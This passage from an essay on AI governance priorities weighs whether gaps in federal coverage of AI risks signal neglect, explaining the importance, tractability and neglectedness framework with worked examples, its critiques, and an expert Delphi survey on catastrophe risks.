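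Waiting for evidence is riskier when lawmaking is slow, because passing a law takes more time after the evidence arrives. The delay of 664 days that Hung and colleagues report is less alarming than it sounds, because it was for a section of a flood-forecasting act that set up a research fellowship and named AI as a possible research priority. Another of their slow cases, at 445 days, was an act on AI training for government purchasing staff. Neither shows how fast Congress would move in an emergency. But the count starts when someone proposes a text and includes only texts that passed, so it leaves out the years before a first draft and every bill that failed. If evidence on multi-agent risks took a year to arrive and a law then took 664 days, the law would be in time only if the harm did not occur for almost three years.

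Casper and colleagues add the historical objection that industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all called for more evidence to delay action. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a reason to ask who benefits from a delay, though it doesn't show that every request for evidence is a tactic. Casper and colleagues also quote a 2024 article in which Bommasani and others call for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy. The option argument implies roughly the same standard, which leaves room for process rules such as incident reporting.

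### What the presumption assumes about institutions

All four arguments describe what a good institution might do. To presume that a real one has done it, we must also make assumptions about how its officials learn. A city gets roughly enough bread because a baker sees the unsold loaves, loses money on them, and bakes fewer the next day. Officials similarly need to see their mistakes, face some consequence for them, and adjust.

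To set sound priorities, officials have to *see the risk*. Narayanan and Kapoor find that strikingly little is known about how malicious actors use AI, and note that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it contains what journalists chose to cover. Officials also have to *bear some of the consequences of being wrong*. A legislator who overlooks a slow harm may have left office before it becomes visible, and most of the damage will fall on other people. Finally, officials have to *revise their priorities*, which requires staff with a duty to reassess them and a procedure for changing them. The veto points that delay resilience policy would also delay these revisions.

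Bank fraud comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Victims complain, banks count their losses, and existing agencies answer for the results, so a shortage of AI-specific rules on fraud is weak evidence of a mistake. But Hung and colleagues observe that the gaps in federal coverage tend to fall where harms are complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. Indirect and cumulative harms are hard to see, and officials seldom face consequences for a failure that was nobody's job to prevent. If that observation is right, the presumption is least credible for many of the risks that federal policy leaves uncovered.

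## The case for weighing importance, tractability and neglectedness together

Both presumptions let an analyst judge a coverage gap without estimating how bad the risk is or what more effort would achieve. Under the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, she has to estimate both and multiply them by a third factor, the shortage of existing effort. A risk with little coverage then ranks highly only if it is also serious and reducible.

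### From choosing charities to a formula

Philanthropists developed the framework to decide what to fund. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell was running GiveWell Labs, a project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky (2012) reported in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* that the project had spent several months on "strategic cause selection", which means choosing a field before choosing grants within it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection*, philanthropists seem to think least carefully about this choice, yet it probably accounts for most of the variation in how much good they do. An early post on the GiveWell blog lists the criteria as importance, tractability and crowdedness, the opposite of neglectedness.

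GiveWell Labs wanted fields it could commit money and staff time to for years, as Karnofsky explains in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*. It had to choose them before it knew whether it would fund research, advocacy, or work on the details of a law that was already changing. Readers of gap analyses are in a similar position because they have a list of risks but no list of projects. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic cause selection* gives lead exposure as an example of a field that met all three criteria, with a large burden of disease, proven remedies and little philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's lead fund spent $42 million in its first year, more than tripling philanthropic spending on the problem.

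The criteria were informal at first. In 2016 Robert Wiblin published a quantitative version for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, now titled *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. A later revision, described in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, defined tractability (or "solvability") as the share of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources devoted to it. Doubling might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow.

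This definition prevents an analyst from counting the same fact twice. Without it, she might rate AI welfare as highly neglected because hardly anyone works on it, and then as highly tractable because all the easy work is still available. If she instead asks what doubling the resources would achieve, the small size of the field affects only its neglectedness.

### Splitting marginal value into three factors

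Let I be the value of solving the whole problem, R the resources people already devote to it, and p(R) the share of the problem that those resources solve. The good done so far is I × p(R). One more unit of resources therefore has a marginal value of

I × dp/dR.

A small change in ln R equals the change in R divided by R, so we can write the same quantity as

I × dp/d(ln R) × 1/R.

The first factor is importance. The second is tractability, the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources. The third is neglectedness, the proportional increase that one more unit of resources represents.

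Suppose solving a problem is worth $1 billion, people have put $10 million into it, and tractability is 0.1. Another $1 million raises the effort by 10%, which solves about 1% of the problem and does about $10 million of good. If people had already put in $100 million, the same $1 million would raise the effort by only 1%, solve about 0.1% of the problem and do about $1 million of good, roughly equal to its cost.

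80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, so analysts can add scores instead of multiplying. A two-point difference represents a tenfold difference. A problem with $10 million of direct annual spending gets 8 points for neglectedness, and one with $100 million gets 6. A problem gets 6 points for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and 4 if doubling would solve 1%. The organization uses the totals to compare problems and advises against relying on them as absolute estimates of impact.

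### Why each doubling might do equal good

The split is only algebra, so it holds for any curve p(R). It becomes much more useful if tractability stays roughly constant as effort grows, because an analyst can then judge it without knowing exactly how far the work has progressed. Constant tractability means returns are logarithmic, so going from $1 million to $2 million solves as much of the problem as going from $100 million to $200 million. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* starts from this assumption, writes total impact as I × T × log(resources), where T is tractability, and differentiates it to get the product of the three factors.

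Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to expect such returns when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Cotton-Barratt models a problem that stays unsolved until total spending reaches some threshold. If we can't even guess the threshold's order of magnitude, a reasonable starting point is to treat every order of magnitude between a lower and an upper bound as equally likely. Each doubling of the total then has the same chance of success. Once people have spent z without success, the chance that the next unit solves the problem is

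1/(z × ln(y/z)),

where y is the upper bound. If y is a thousand times z, the next doubling has about a 10% chance of success.

In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) then added B, the benefit of having a solution a year sooner. The value of immediate research was then kB/z, where k depends on the chance of eventual success and the likely difficulty. B corresponds to importance, k to tractability and 1/z to neglectedness. As a rough example, Cotton-Barratt assumed that fusion research receives $5 billion a year, has a potential benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and has a 50% chance of succeeding by the time it has received a hundred times its present resources. Under these assumptions, another dollar would produce about $22 of benefit.

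He hadn't set out to reproduce the three factors and took the match as some evidence that they are robust. But the match depends on assuming that we don't know how difficult a problem is. Someone who knows that a safeguard needs a $50 million laboratory shouldn't expect the first $1 million to achieve much.

A similar argument applies to whole fields that contain many problems, as AI governance does. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) considers a field, such as research or lobbying for a set of related laws, whose problems range smoothly in difficulty over several orders of magnitude. If people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold rise in difficulty yields roughly as many solved problems as the last, at ten times the cost. The benefits therefore grow roughly with the logarithm of spending, provided that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable. Cotton-Barratt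 found support for this pattern in data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research.

The approximation can fail early or late in a field's development, though, and risks with hardly any coverage may still be at the early stage. A bibliography on the EA Forum's *Neglectedness* page includes an argument by Saulius Šimčikas that a cause can be *too* neglected, because the first people to work on it have to do the setup work. If economic risks need institutions that don't exist yet, as Franklin argued, the first doublings of effort may achieve less than later ones.

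### How much tractability can vary

Analysts can look up spending and estimate harm, but judging tractability means forecasting the results of work that nobody has done. If tractability could take any value, knowing a problem's importance and neglectedness would be little help in setting priorities. Thomas Kwa argued in a 2022 post on the EA Forum that most problems people seriously consider fall within about a hundredfold range of tractability.

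*ITN 201*, an essay by the forum writer Lizka on pitfalls in these estimates, summarizes the reasoning. If returns are logarithmic and one doubling of effort solves 10% of a baseline problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort, to get equally far. Most problems that are solvable at all seem easier than that. One of Kwa's examples of a very hard problem was starting a Mars colony. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and people rarely neglect such a problem if it is also large.

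The scoring tables from 80,000 Hours allow for eight orders of magnitude in importance, six in neglectedness and four in solvability. Kwa's argument would cut the range for solvability to two. Cotton-Barratt's formula also limits how much tractability can vary, because the upper bound on difficulty appears only inside a logarithm. Raising that bound from ten times past spending to a million times divides tractability by only six.

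The range doesn't apply to every problem. Cotton-Barratt's exceptions include perpetual motion machines, which are probably impossible, and sending people to other stars, which nobody could do soon at any price. AI welfare might be similar for now. If researchers can't tell which systems can suffer, a second law protecting those systems may achieve as little as the first.

An analyst can also misuse the range by defining a problem too broadly. In an example from *ITN 201*, a plan to vaccinate 100 people grows to include another 100,000 in a war zone. Importance rises about a thousandfold and existing spending hardly changes. If the analyst assumes tractability can fall at most a hundredfold, the plan now scores at least ten times higher, although the next dollar will vaccinate the same people as before. An analyst can make the same mistake by scoring a broad row of a risk catalogue as one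 problem. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" covers both a few firms' control of powerful AI and rising inequality across society, but a rule that affects the first may do little about the second.

### When low effort is a good sign

Even with diminishing returns, an uncovered risk isn't necessarily a good place for more effort. Suppose a government has spread its effort so that the last unit does equal good on every risk, judged by its own view of importance. If G is the importance it assigns to a risk, then G × T/R is the same for every risk. A risk then gets little effort only because the government considers it minor or hard to reduce, and the next unit does no more good there than on a crowded risk.

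Someone who thinks the risk is K times as important as the government thinks it is should replace G with KG. By her standards, effort on that risk does K times as much good as effort elsewhere. Paul Christiano reached this result with a more general argument in 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014). He argued that people who care ten times more than average about animal suffering should expect about ten times the return from reducing it, other things being equal. He thought the argument also applied to politicians deciding how to use their attention and political capital.

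Anyone who presumes that institutions have set sound priorities assumes that K is close to 1 for the risks they leave out, while anyone who presumes neglect assumes that K is large for those risks or that the government has misjudged their tractability. 80,000 Hours says that neglectedness is a good proxy only where other people neglect a problem for bad reasons, and gives the interests of future generations as an example of something society greatly undervalues.

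K is only partly a matter of opinion. Christiano suggests valuing the deaths and property damage from a disaster at what society pays to prevent them in other settings. If a government spends far less on an AI risk than its usual valuation of lives and property implies, it is making a mistake by its own standards.

The argument works best for measures that a government almost adopts. Christiano warns that an option society has never seriously considered could be arbitrarily bad. An amendment on market concentration that narrowly failed would therefore be a better candidate than a first statute on AI welfare.

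### Power centralization and dangerous capabilities

The calculation below applies the framework to coverage data. It is only an illustration, because it uses document counts as a proxy for effort. The counts come from Hung and colleagues. The estimates of importance come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no additional AI-specific measures. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to intangibles such as democratic norms.

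The two risks are power centralization and dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception, weapons design or self-proliferation, that increase an AI system's potential to cause mass harm.

| | Power centralization | Dangerous capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 18.0% | 21.5% | 0.84 |
| Documents that mention the risk | 21 | 123 | 0.17 |
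| Documents with detailed measures | 1 | 40 | 0.025 |
| Chance (%) divided by mentions | 0.86 | 0.17 | 4.9 |
| Chance (%) divided by detailed documents | 18.0 | 0.54 | 33 |

If power centralization and dangerous capabilities were equally tractable, power centralization would score about 4.9 times higher by mentions and about 33 times higher by detailed documents. Nobody has shown that they are, so each ratio is better read as a break-even point. Power centralization still scores higher by mentions unless it is more than 4.9 times less tractable. For example, if doubling the effort on dangerous capabilities would solve 10% of that problem, doubling the effort on power centralization would have to solve at least 2% of the power centralization problem. By detailed documents, 0.3% would be enough.

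Both break-even points fall within Kwa's hundredfold range, so an ordinary difference in tractability could reverse either ranking. If power centralization were ten times less tractable, it would rank lower when coverage is counted by mentions but would still rank higher when coverage is counted by detailed documents.

The same survey offers weak evidence that the two risks are about equally tractable. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by roughly 39% for power centralization, to 11%, and by roughly 44% for dangerous capabilities, to 12%. Saeri and colleagues caution that a larger fall could also mean that work is already under way or that the risk had more room to fall. The scenario also didn't specify how much effort the measures would take, so the reductions can't be compared with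 a proportional increase in effort. One expert considered power centralization unusually hard to reduce because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

Uncertainty about the catastrophe estimates matters less here. Their 95% intervals run from 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization and from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. With the low end for power centralization and the high end for dangerous capabilities, power centralization still scores 2.7 times as high on mentions. With the opposite ends, it scores 8.6 times as high. The central estimates are so close that nearly all of the difference in scores comes from the document counts.

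### What goes wrong with documents as effort

The number of documents that mention a risk is a poor measure of the effort going into it, because a bill can mention one without adding staff or money. *ITN 201* notes that a widely discussed problem may still get little investment.

The ratio of 33 is also sensitive to small counts, because it depends on a single detailed document about power centralization. One more would cut it to about 17. Overlap between the rows could instead increase power centralization's lead. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system helping to synthesize a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and the separate row for weapons and cyberattacks. If all 112 documents that mention weapons and cyberattacks also count as effort on dangerous capabilities, and none is already among the 123, the lead by mentions rises from 4.9 to 9.4.

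The formula fails when a count is zero, because 1/0 is undefined. AI welfare has no mentions, so it can't get a finite score, however low its estimated importance. The devaluation of human effort has 16 mentions but no detailed documents, so its score is finite if we count mentions and infinite if we count detailed documents. Adding a small number to every count would avoid the infinities, but the choice of number is arbitrary and affects the results. Adding 1 to the detailed counts reduces the lead of power centralization from 33 to 17, while adding 0.1 reduces it only to about 31.

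80,000 Hours has a better-justified solution. It assumes that people are spending at least $1 million on any problem unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise, because even obscure problems usually attract some group. An analyst can check a dollar minimum against the budgets of research groups and charities, but has no similar way to check whether half a document is the right count for an unmentioned risk.

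The largest error probably comes from omitting effort outside the corpus. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from AI in general, while the counts cover only AI-specific documents from one national government. *ITN 201* describes the same mismatch in estimates for "improving institutional decision-making". An estimate can easily use the importance of making all major institutions saner but count only the people who work under that label. This makes the problem look far more neglected than it is, because many other people also help those institutions make better decisions.

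The effort missing from the document counts includes ordinary antitrust enforcement and other governments' work on power centralization, as well as companies' own testing for dangerous capabilities. Nobody can tell from the counts which omission is larger. The two chances of catastrophe are so close that, at equal tractability, power centralization would lose its lead once total effort on it exceeded 84% of total effort on dangerous capabilities.

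### Better measures of effort

80,000 Hours measures neglectedness by annual spending, full-time staff or active supporters. The first two measures also suit AI governance. An analyst could count the money that governments, companies and foundations spend on reducing a risk, or the people whose jobs include reducing it. She could also measure enforcement, because a rule involves little ongoing effort if no one checks whether companies follow it. She would need to count inspectors and investigations as well as penalties, since few fines may mean that companies are obeying the rule.

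Work done for other reasons can also reduce a risk, and an analyst needs to account for it consistently. Most progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims, so 80,000 Hours leaves that research out of its measure of effort and instead gives ageing a lower solvability score. For power centralization, an analyst could include antitrust staff in R, or leave them out and assume that doubling the AI-specific effort would solve less of the problem. Doing neither would exaggerate the value of new work.

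This year's budget can be a misleading measure of neglectedness when fields grow at different speeds, because returns diminish with total spending to date. In Cotton-Barratt's model, that total is five times the current annual budget if the budget has always grown by 25% a year, but only twice if it has doubled every year. Two risks with the same budget today could therefore differ in neglectedness by a factor of 2.5.

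Analysts will often be unsure how many people (R) work on a risk, and should then average the possible values of 1/R, not of R. If R is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, averaging R gives 505, which would make each additional person worth about 0.002 of a doubling of effort.

The true figure is either 0.1 or 0.001, and the average of the two is about 0.05, or 25 times as much. Nearly all of that average comes from the case with the small headcount, so an analyst who casually allows for the possibility that almost nobody works on a risk can make the risk look extremely promising. She should search for existing work before giving that possibility much weight.

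She doesn't need precise figures for all 24 risks. If she knows the break-even point for a pair, she only has to find out whether the real effort is above or below it. Suppose a rough count found 200 people working against power centralization and 2,000 on dangerous capabilities. If the two risks were equally tractable, each number could be off by a factor of two without changing their order. If the count found 900 and 1,000, the order would depend on tractability and on who counted as working on each risk.

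## The case for estimating marginal value directly

Critics of the three-factor framework would rather ask directly what one more unit of effort on a risk would achieve, and they treat low current effort as at most a rough clue. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, lists several things people mean when they call a cause neglected. They may mean that more resources would support unusually promising work, that they care about the cause much more than society does, or that few people or dollars are going to it. An analyst wants to know how promising the next piece of work would be. Society's concern and spending are easier to measure, but Oesterheld argues that they matter only as proxies, and that converting them into marginal value requires knowing the scale and shape of the returns curve. A count of documents is a weaker proxy still, because it only approximates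 spending.

Calling a risk neglected also requires a comparison, since nearly every risk gets less than it would under an unlimited budget. Multi-agent risks, mentioned in 9 federal documents, look neglected next to security vulnerabilities, mentioned in 332, but well covered next to AI welfare, mentioned in none. The comparison is useful only when someone is choosing between the risks compared. A Senate aide with time to draft one more clause might have to choose between multi-agent risks and power centralization, which 21 documents mention. She would learn more by asking what each clause would do than by comparing 9 with 21.

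### Factors that cancel

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, attacks the framework's algebra. 80,000 Hours multiplies three ratios:

The marginal value of a dollar, meaning the good done per extra dollar, equals (good done / share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar).

The middle terms cancel and leave good done per extra dollar. Multiplying and dividing by any other quantity would give the same result, and the essay's joking example is the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones*. Another objection in the essay is that the percentage increase can fall even when a donor gives more. A $100 gift to a charity that has already received $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, but a $200 gift to one that has received $1 million is only a 0.02% increase.

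A related objection is that anyone who knows all three factors already knows the marginal value. If she can judge tractability only by working out what the next million dollars would buy, she has already estimated the marginal value and doesn't need the other two factors.

Defenders reply that the factors are supposed to cancel, so multiplying them gives the right quantity and leaves nothing out. The split is useful if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Few people could say how much good another $1,000 would do for technical AI safety, but people might be able to say how valuable a solution would be, how many researchers are looking for one, and roughly what twice as many would achieve. The falling percentage isn't a flaw either, because if returns are logarithmic and the two charities are otherwise alike, the $200 gift does a fifth as much good as the $100 gift.

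So the framework is worth using when the analyst can estimate its factors but not the result. Sometimes she can estimate the result directly. Suppose a health agency has $5 million to spend. It expects a unit that checks AI diagnostic tools in hospitals to prevent 40 serious injuries a year, and a team that investigates insurers' algorithms to prevent 25. The agency can rank these options without knowing how many injuries AI causes nationwide or what anyone else spends on preventing them. The estimate of 40 should already account for how many faulty tools hospitals catch themselves, so giving the hospital unit extra credit for low coverage would count the shortage of effort twice.

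An empty row in a gap analysis rarely comes with a proposal like this, though, so there may be nothing to estimate directly. Christiano, whose note for 80,000 Hours used differences in values to argue for higher returns, conceded that a detailed look at actual opportunities in principle always supersedes that kind of reasoning. He still thought people would need it because they build skills and organizations before they know which opportunities will arise, and they have to choose what to investigate. Even when they have time to investigate, they usually can't evaluate an opportunity precisely, so they rely on what others have chosen to support.

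Choosing what to investigate is most clearly necessary in gap analyses. An analyst with 24 risks could use the three factors to pick five, then estimate the marginal value of specific proposals for those five. She would rank the five by these direct estimates and rely on the factors only to set aside the other 19.

### When early effort achieves little

Neglected problems are attractive mainly because returns usually diminish as more people work on a problem. Saulius Šimčikas questioned this reasoning in *A cause can be too neglected* (2020) after looking into baitfish, fish stocking and rodents bred as food for pet snakes, which seemingly nobody was working on. Anyone who started would have to build knowledge from scratch, found an organization staffed by beginners, and persuade supporters to care about a problem they had never heard of. By contrast, someone who wanted to expand a suicide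 hotline could fund an existing organization and learn from people who already ran one.

Set-up costs make the best choice depend on the size of the investment. Suppose a new inspectorate for multi-agent risks would cost $5 million to establish, and each $1 million after that would prevent 10 units of harm. An established programme on another risk prevents 4 units per $1 million. A funder with $1 million should choose the established programme, because that isn't enough to set up the inspectorate. Above about $8.3 million, the inspectorate prevents more harm. With $10 million, for example, it prevents 50 units, compared with 40 for the established programme.

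This problem affects direct estimation as much as the three factors. Someone who asked only what the next dollar would achieve would never fund the inspectorate, so she has to estimate the return on the whole planned investment. Šimčikas considers set-up costs only a minor argument against new causes, partly because early work can reveal how promising a cause is. The costs may also be lower than they look if expertise carries over. For example, animal advocates could use their experience with legislation to help baitfish, but he doubts that their campaigns against well-known consumer brands would transfer.

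Some projects deliver little value until they are finished. *Against neglectedness* calls these "clustered value problems" and gives the example of eliminating an infectious disease. If a vaccine needs a fixed amount of work, the hundredth researcher contributes as much as the first, so having many researchers already is no reason for others to avoid the project. This holds if the amount of work is known and somebody will finish it. When nobody knows how much work remains, Cotton-Barratt's model applies again, and each additional researcher is less likely to be the one who completes the vaccine.

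Donny Feng argues that most real fields follow an S-shaped curve of slow progress, then rapid growth, then saturation. Returns diminish from the start where each piece of work stands alone, as when a charity hands out bed nets against malaria. They can rise where a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, where upfront costs are large, or where people get better with practice. Feng's main example is solar power. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewable energy in the first half of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, so Feng thinks it is just entering its growth phase. These figures show that there is room for more solar power, but not that the next million dollars would start something the other $386 billion had not, which it would have to do to achieve more good than the last million.

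Growing coalitions might also produce rising returns. *Neglectedness is overrated*, a 2025 post, uses the example of slavery, which the British Empire abolished in 1833 and the United States in the 1860s, when it was highly profitable. The post credits mass mobilization and alliances such as the one between Quakers and evangelical Christians. It urges effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, to join popular movements where extra support could speed up change. One commenter replied that the usual case for neglected causes doesn't treat such support as wasted. Time and money are limited, so a supporter needs a specific reason to expect more from a popular cause than from an obscure one. The history of abolition doesn't provide one, because a movement can succeed even if its thousandth campaigner achieves no more than its tenth.

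If a bill on a well-covered AI risk is two votes short of passing, a week of lobbying for it could achieve more than a week spent on a risk for which nobody has drafted anything. High coverage can also raise the value of a different kind of effort. A comment under *Against neglectedness* suggests modelling effective resources as the square root of funding times talent. If the same were true of rules and inspectors, quadrupling the rules on a risk would double the value of one more inspector, so a risk that appears in hundreds of documents could be the best place to hire one.

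The framework's algebra allows for all of this, because it holds for any returns curve. But an analyst can no longer treat tractability as roughly constant. She has to know where on the curve the risk lies, and if she knows that, she can probably estimate the return directly.

### Counting one fact three times

If an analyst defines tractability as what doubling the effort would achieve, she avoids counting a shortage of effort under both neglectedness and tractability. With a looser definition, she can count it under both and again under importance, because a risk that nobody has reduced also looks more important.

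Suppose two risks would each do 100 units of harm if nobody worked on them, and each doubling of staff removes 10 units. Risk A has 80 people working on it and 60 units of harm left. Risk B has 10 people and 90 units left. One more person does eight times as much good on B as on A, because she increases B's staff by a proportion eight times as large. A careless analyst might say that B is 1.5 times as important (90 against 60), eight times as tractable (because the next person achieves eight times as much) and eight times as neglected, and conclude that it is 96 times as promising.

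To avoid this, she can ask how much harm each risk would do if nobody were working on it, and how tractable it is compared with risks that get equally little effort. Importance is easy to misjudge when using estimates from elsewhere. Experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues estimated the chances of catastrophe assuming no *additional* AI-specific measures, so their estimates describe the danger that remains after existing protection. If that protection had already removed a third of the danger from dangerous capabilities and none from power centralization, the full chance for dangerous capabilities would be about 32% instead of 21.5%. Power centralization's lead by mentions would then fall from 4.9 to 3.3.

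Scores can also turn an opinion into a number without adding evidence. Suppose each of the three factors is uncertain by a factor of three in either direction. An enthusiast who picks the highest value for each gets a total 27 times the central estimate, and a sceptic who picks the lowest gets one twenty-seventh of it. Their totals differ by a factor of 729, even though both used only defensible values.

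Direct estimates have the same weakness, since the estimate that the hospital unit would prevent 40 injuries also depends on somebody's guesses about how many faulty tools it would find. Writing down three factors at least lets a sceptic dispute one of them. An analyst can also test her result by changing every input at once in the direction a sceptic would choose, which is a harsher test than varying them one at a time. If power centralization still ranked above dangerous capabilities after that, the ranking would be more than a restatement of her opinion.

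### Why the reason for low effort matters

An analyst who finds that little effort goes into a risk needs to consider why, as well as accounting for set-up costs and double counting. Low effort points to an opportunity only if its cause is independent of the risk's importance and tractability. If officials skipped a risk because it was minor, its low importance offsets the advantage of having few others working on it. But an omission that happened because a committee ran out of time doesn't suggest that the risk is minor or intractable.

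A hypothetical catalogue lists 100 risks, 30 of which *merit action*, meaning they are severe and reducible enough that institutions should address them. The table shows how much evidence a lack of coverage provides about whether a risk merits action, under three assumptions about how institutions choose which risks to cover.

| How institutions choose | Uncovered, of the 30 that merit action | Uncovered, of the other 70 | Chance that an uncovered risk merits action |
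|---|---|---|---|
| Better than chance (they omit 20% and 60%) | 6 | 42 | 12.5% |
| No better than chance (they omit 40% of both) | 12 | 28 | 30% |
| Worse than chance (they omit 60% and 40%) | 18 | 28 | 39% |

An analyst who knew nothing about coverage would put the chance that any given risk in the catalogue merits action at 30%. Learning that institutions don't cover a risk raises that figure only if they select worse than chance, omitting a larger share of the risks that merit action than of the rest.

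Showing that institutions are indifferent to merit is therefore not enough to establish that serious risks are concentrated in the gaps. Under indifference, an uncovered risk is exactly as likely to merit action as one drawn at random (the middle row). For the defender of presumed neglect who thinks institutions omit 80% of minor risks and 75% of serious ones, the probability is slightly lower, at 29%. To support the claim of concentration, an analyst has to argue that something about serious risks *makes* institutions avoid them. Companies may fight hardest against rules on their most profitable products, and these may also do the most damage, or the harms that build up slowly enough to escape notice may also grow the largest. Either could be true, but an analyst can't establish it from a coverage count.

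The share of uncovered risks that merit action also depends on the share in the whole catalogue. If only 5 of the 100 risks merited action, just 7% of the uncovered risks would merit it, even if institutions chose worse than chance, at the rates in the last row. A catalogue that aims to be comprehensive, as the AI Risk Repository does, may well contain a low share of risks that merit action.

Analysts can avoid the problem by comparing only risks that look equally important and tractable to them, if they know at least as much as the officials who allocated the effort. If they know less, and one of two risks that look the same to them gets a tenth of the attention, the officials may have been biased or may have known something the analysts don't.

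In the comments on *Against neglectedness*, its author raised a sharper version of this worry. The usual argument for diminishing returns is that sensible people do the most valuable work in a field first. If they also choose fields sensibly, a crowded field is probably crowded because it deserves to be. Another commenter found this persuasive at first glance, but replied that people choose more rationally within a cause than between causes. The same may be true in government. An agency's fraud staff can compare two possible fraud rules, but there may be nobody whose job is to compare fraud with multi-agent risks.

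The essay also describes how effort can be badly distributed within a popular field. Of 76 UK animal charities on a Wikipedia list, its author counted only 4 that seemed to focus on factory farming, which he expected most effective altruists to consider the most important near-term problem in that field. In climate policy, some activists campaign for nuclear power and others against it, and a simple total counts both as effort on the climate. In a gap analysis, a bill to tighten a rule and a bill to repeal it would likewise both add to coverage.

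The likely reason for an omission can help an analyst decide which row of the table applies. Legislators answer to voters, and AI systems don't vote, so AI welfare would probably get little coverage whether or not the systems could suffer. Its zero in the federal count is therefore almost no evidence about its merit. The same goes for harms to foreigners or to future generations. Low effort is stronger evidence against working on a problem when the people able to fix it would profit from doing so. If AI purchasing agents kept bankrupting the firms that used them, those firms would have a strong reason to pay for a remedy, and their inaction would suggest that the problem was rare or hard to solve. Firms have no such reason to fix multi-agent harms that fall on bystanders.

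A known difference in values is therefore better evidence of an opportunity than low effort alone. Even then, Christiano advises in a note for 80,000 Hours that people compare themselves with whoever cares least about a cause but still finds it worth funding, rather than with the average member of society. An analyst who cares 50 times as much about AI welfare as a typical senator, but only twice as much as the least committed foundation that funds it, should expect an advantage closer to twofold than fiftyfold.

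The reason a risk receives little effort also affects what kind of work is worth doing. If people overlook the risk because they reason badly about small probabilities, their attention may grow as the danger becomes more visible, and a short publicity campaign could achieve a lot. If they overlook it because they don't care about the victims, better evidence may change little, and the victims may need dedicated advocates for decades.

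### How low effort can still raise the return

A risk can be less likely than another to merit action and still be the better place for the next unit of effort, because marginal value depends on how much others are already doing as well as on the risk itself. The table above is about merit, which depends on the risk itself.

Suppose covered risks get ten times as much effort as uncovered ones. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, that all risks that merit action are equally valuable to reduce, and that work on risks that don't achieves nothing. Then the expected return on one more unit of effort is proportional to the chance that the risk merits action, divided by the effort it already gets.

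| How institutions choose | Uncovered risks that merit action | Covered risks that merit action | Return on an uncovered risk, relative to a covered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | 12.5% | 46% | 2.7 times |
| No better than chance | 30% | 30% | 10 times |
| Worse than chance | 39% | 22% | 18 times |

Even when institutions choose well, as in the first row, the expected return is 2.7 times as high for the uncovered risk, because the tenfold difference in effort outweighs the lower chance that the risk merits work. That advantage disappears if covered risks get less than about 3.7 times as much effort as uncovered ones. If an institution shared the analyst's values and spread its effort perfectly, uncovered risks would have no advantage.

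These figures depend on how much effort actually goes into each risk, and documents are a poor measure of that. If an uncovered risk already receives as much effort as a covered one, through laboratories' work or the enforcement of general law, the first row's ratio falls from 2.7 to 0.27. Set-up costs could also eliminate the advantage, since a small grant might achieve nothing if no organization working on the risk exists to receive it.

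An analyst can allow for both effects by adjusting a risk's value before dividing it by effort. Say she values two risks at 10 each, and the first gets 10 units of effort while the second gets 1. The next unit of effort is then worth 1 on the first risk and 10 on the second. If the low effort persuades her that officials know something she doesn't, and she cuts the second risk's value to 4, the next unit there is still worth 4 times as much. She would have to cut the value to 1 before the two risks were equally good choices. How far she should cut it depends on whether the people who allocated the effort could tell a severe, reducible risk from a trivial one.

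## Whether experts can tell severe and tractable risks from the rest

An analyst can't tell from a count of documents whether the people who wrote them could distinguish a severe, reducible risk from a trivial one, but researchers have asked AI specialists similar questions. If specialists can sort the risks in a catalogue, the analyst can use their ratings to estimate importance and tractability, which coverage data lack. If they can't, a busy committee probably couldn't either, and the analyst can infer little from its silence about a risk.

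### How the Delphi study worked

The survey by Saeri and colleagues, which supplied the chances of catastrophe for power centralization and dangerous capabilities, is a Delphi study. Participants in a Delphi study answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their own. Revision lets them correct answers based on misread definitions, and anonymity makes them less likely to defer to the most eminent panelist.

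The 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each had at least two years' experience in a relevant job or had made at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

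For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
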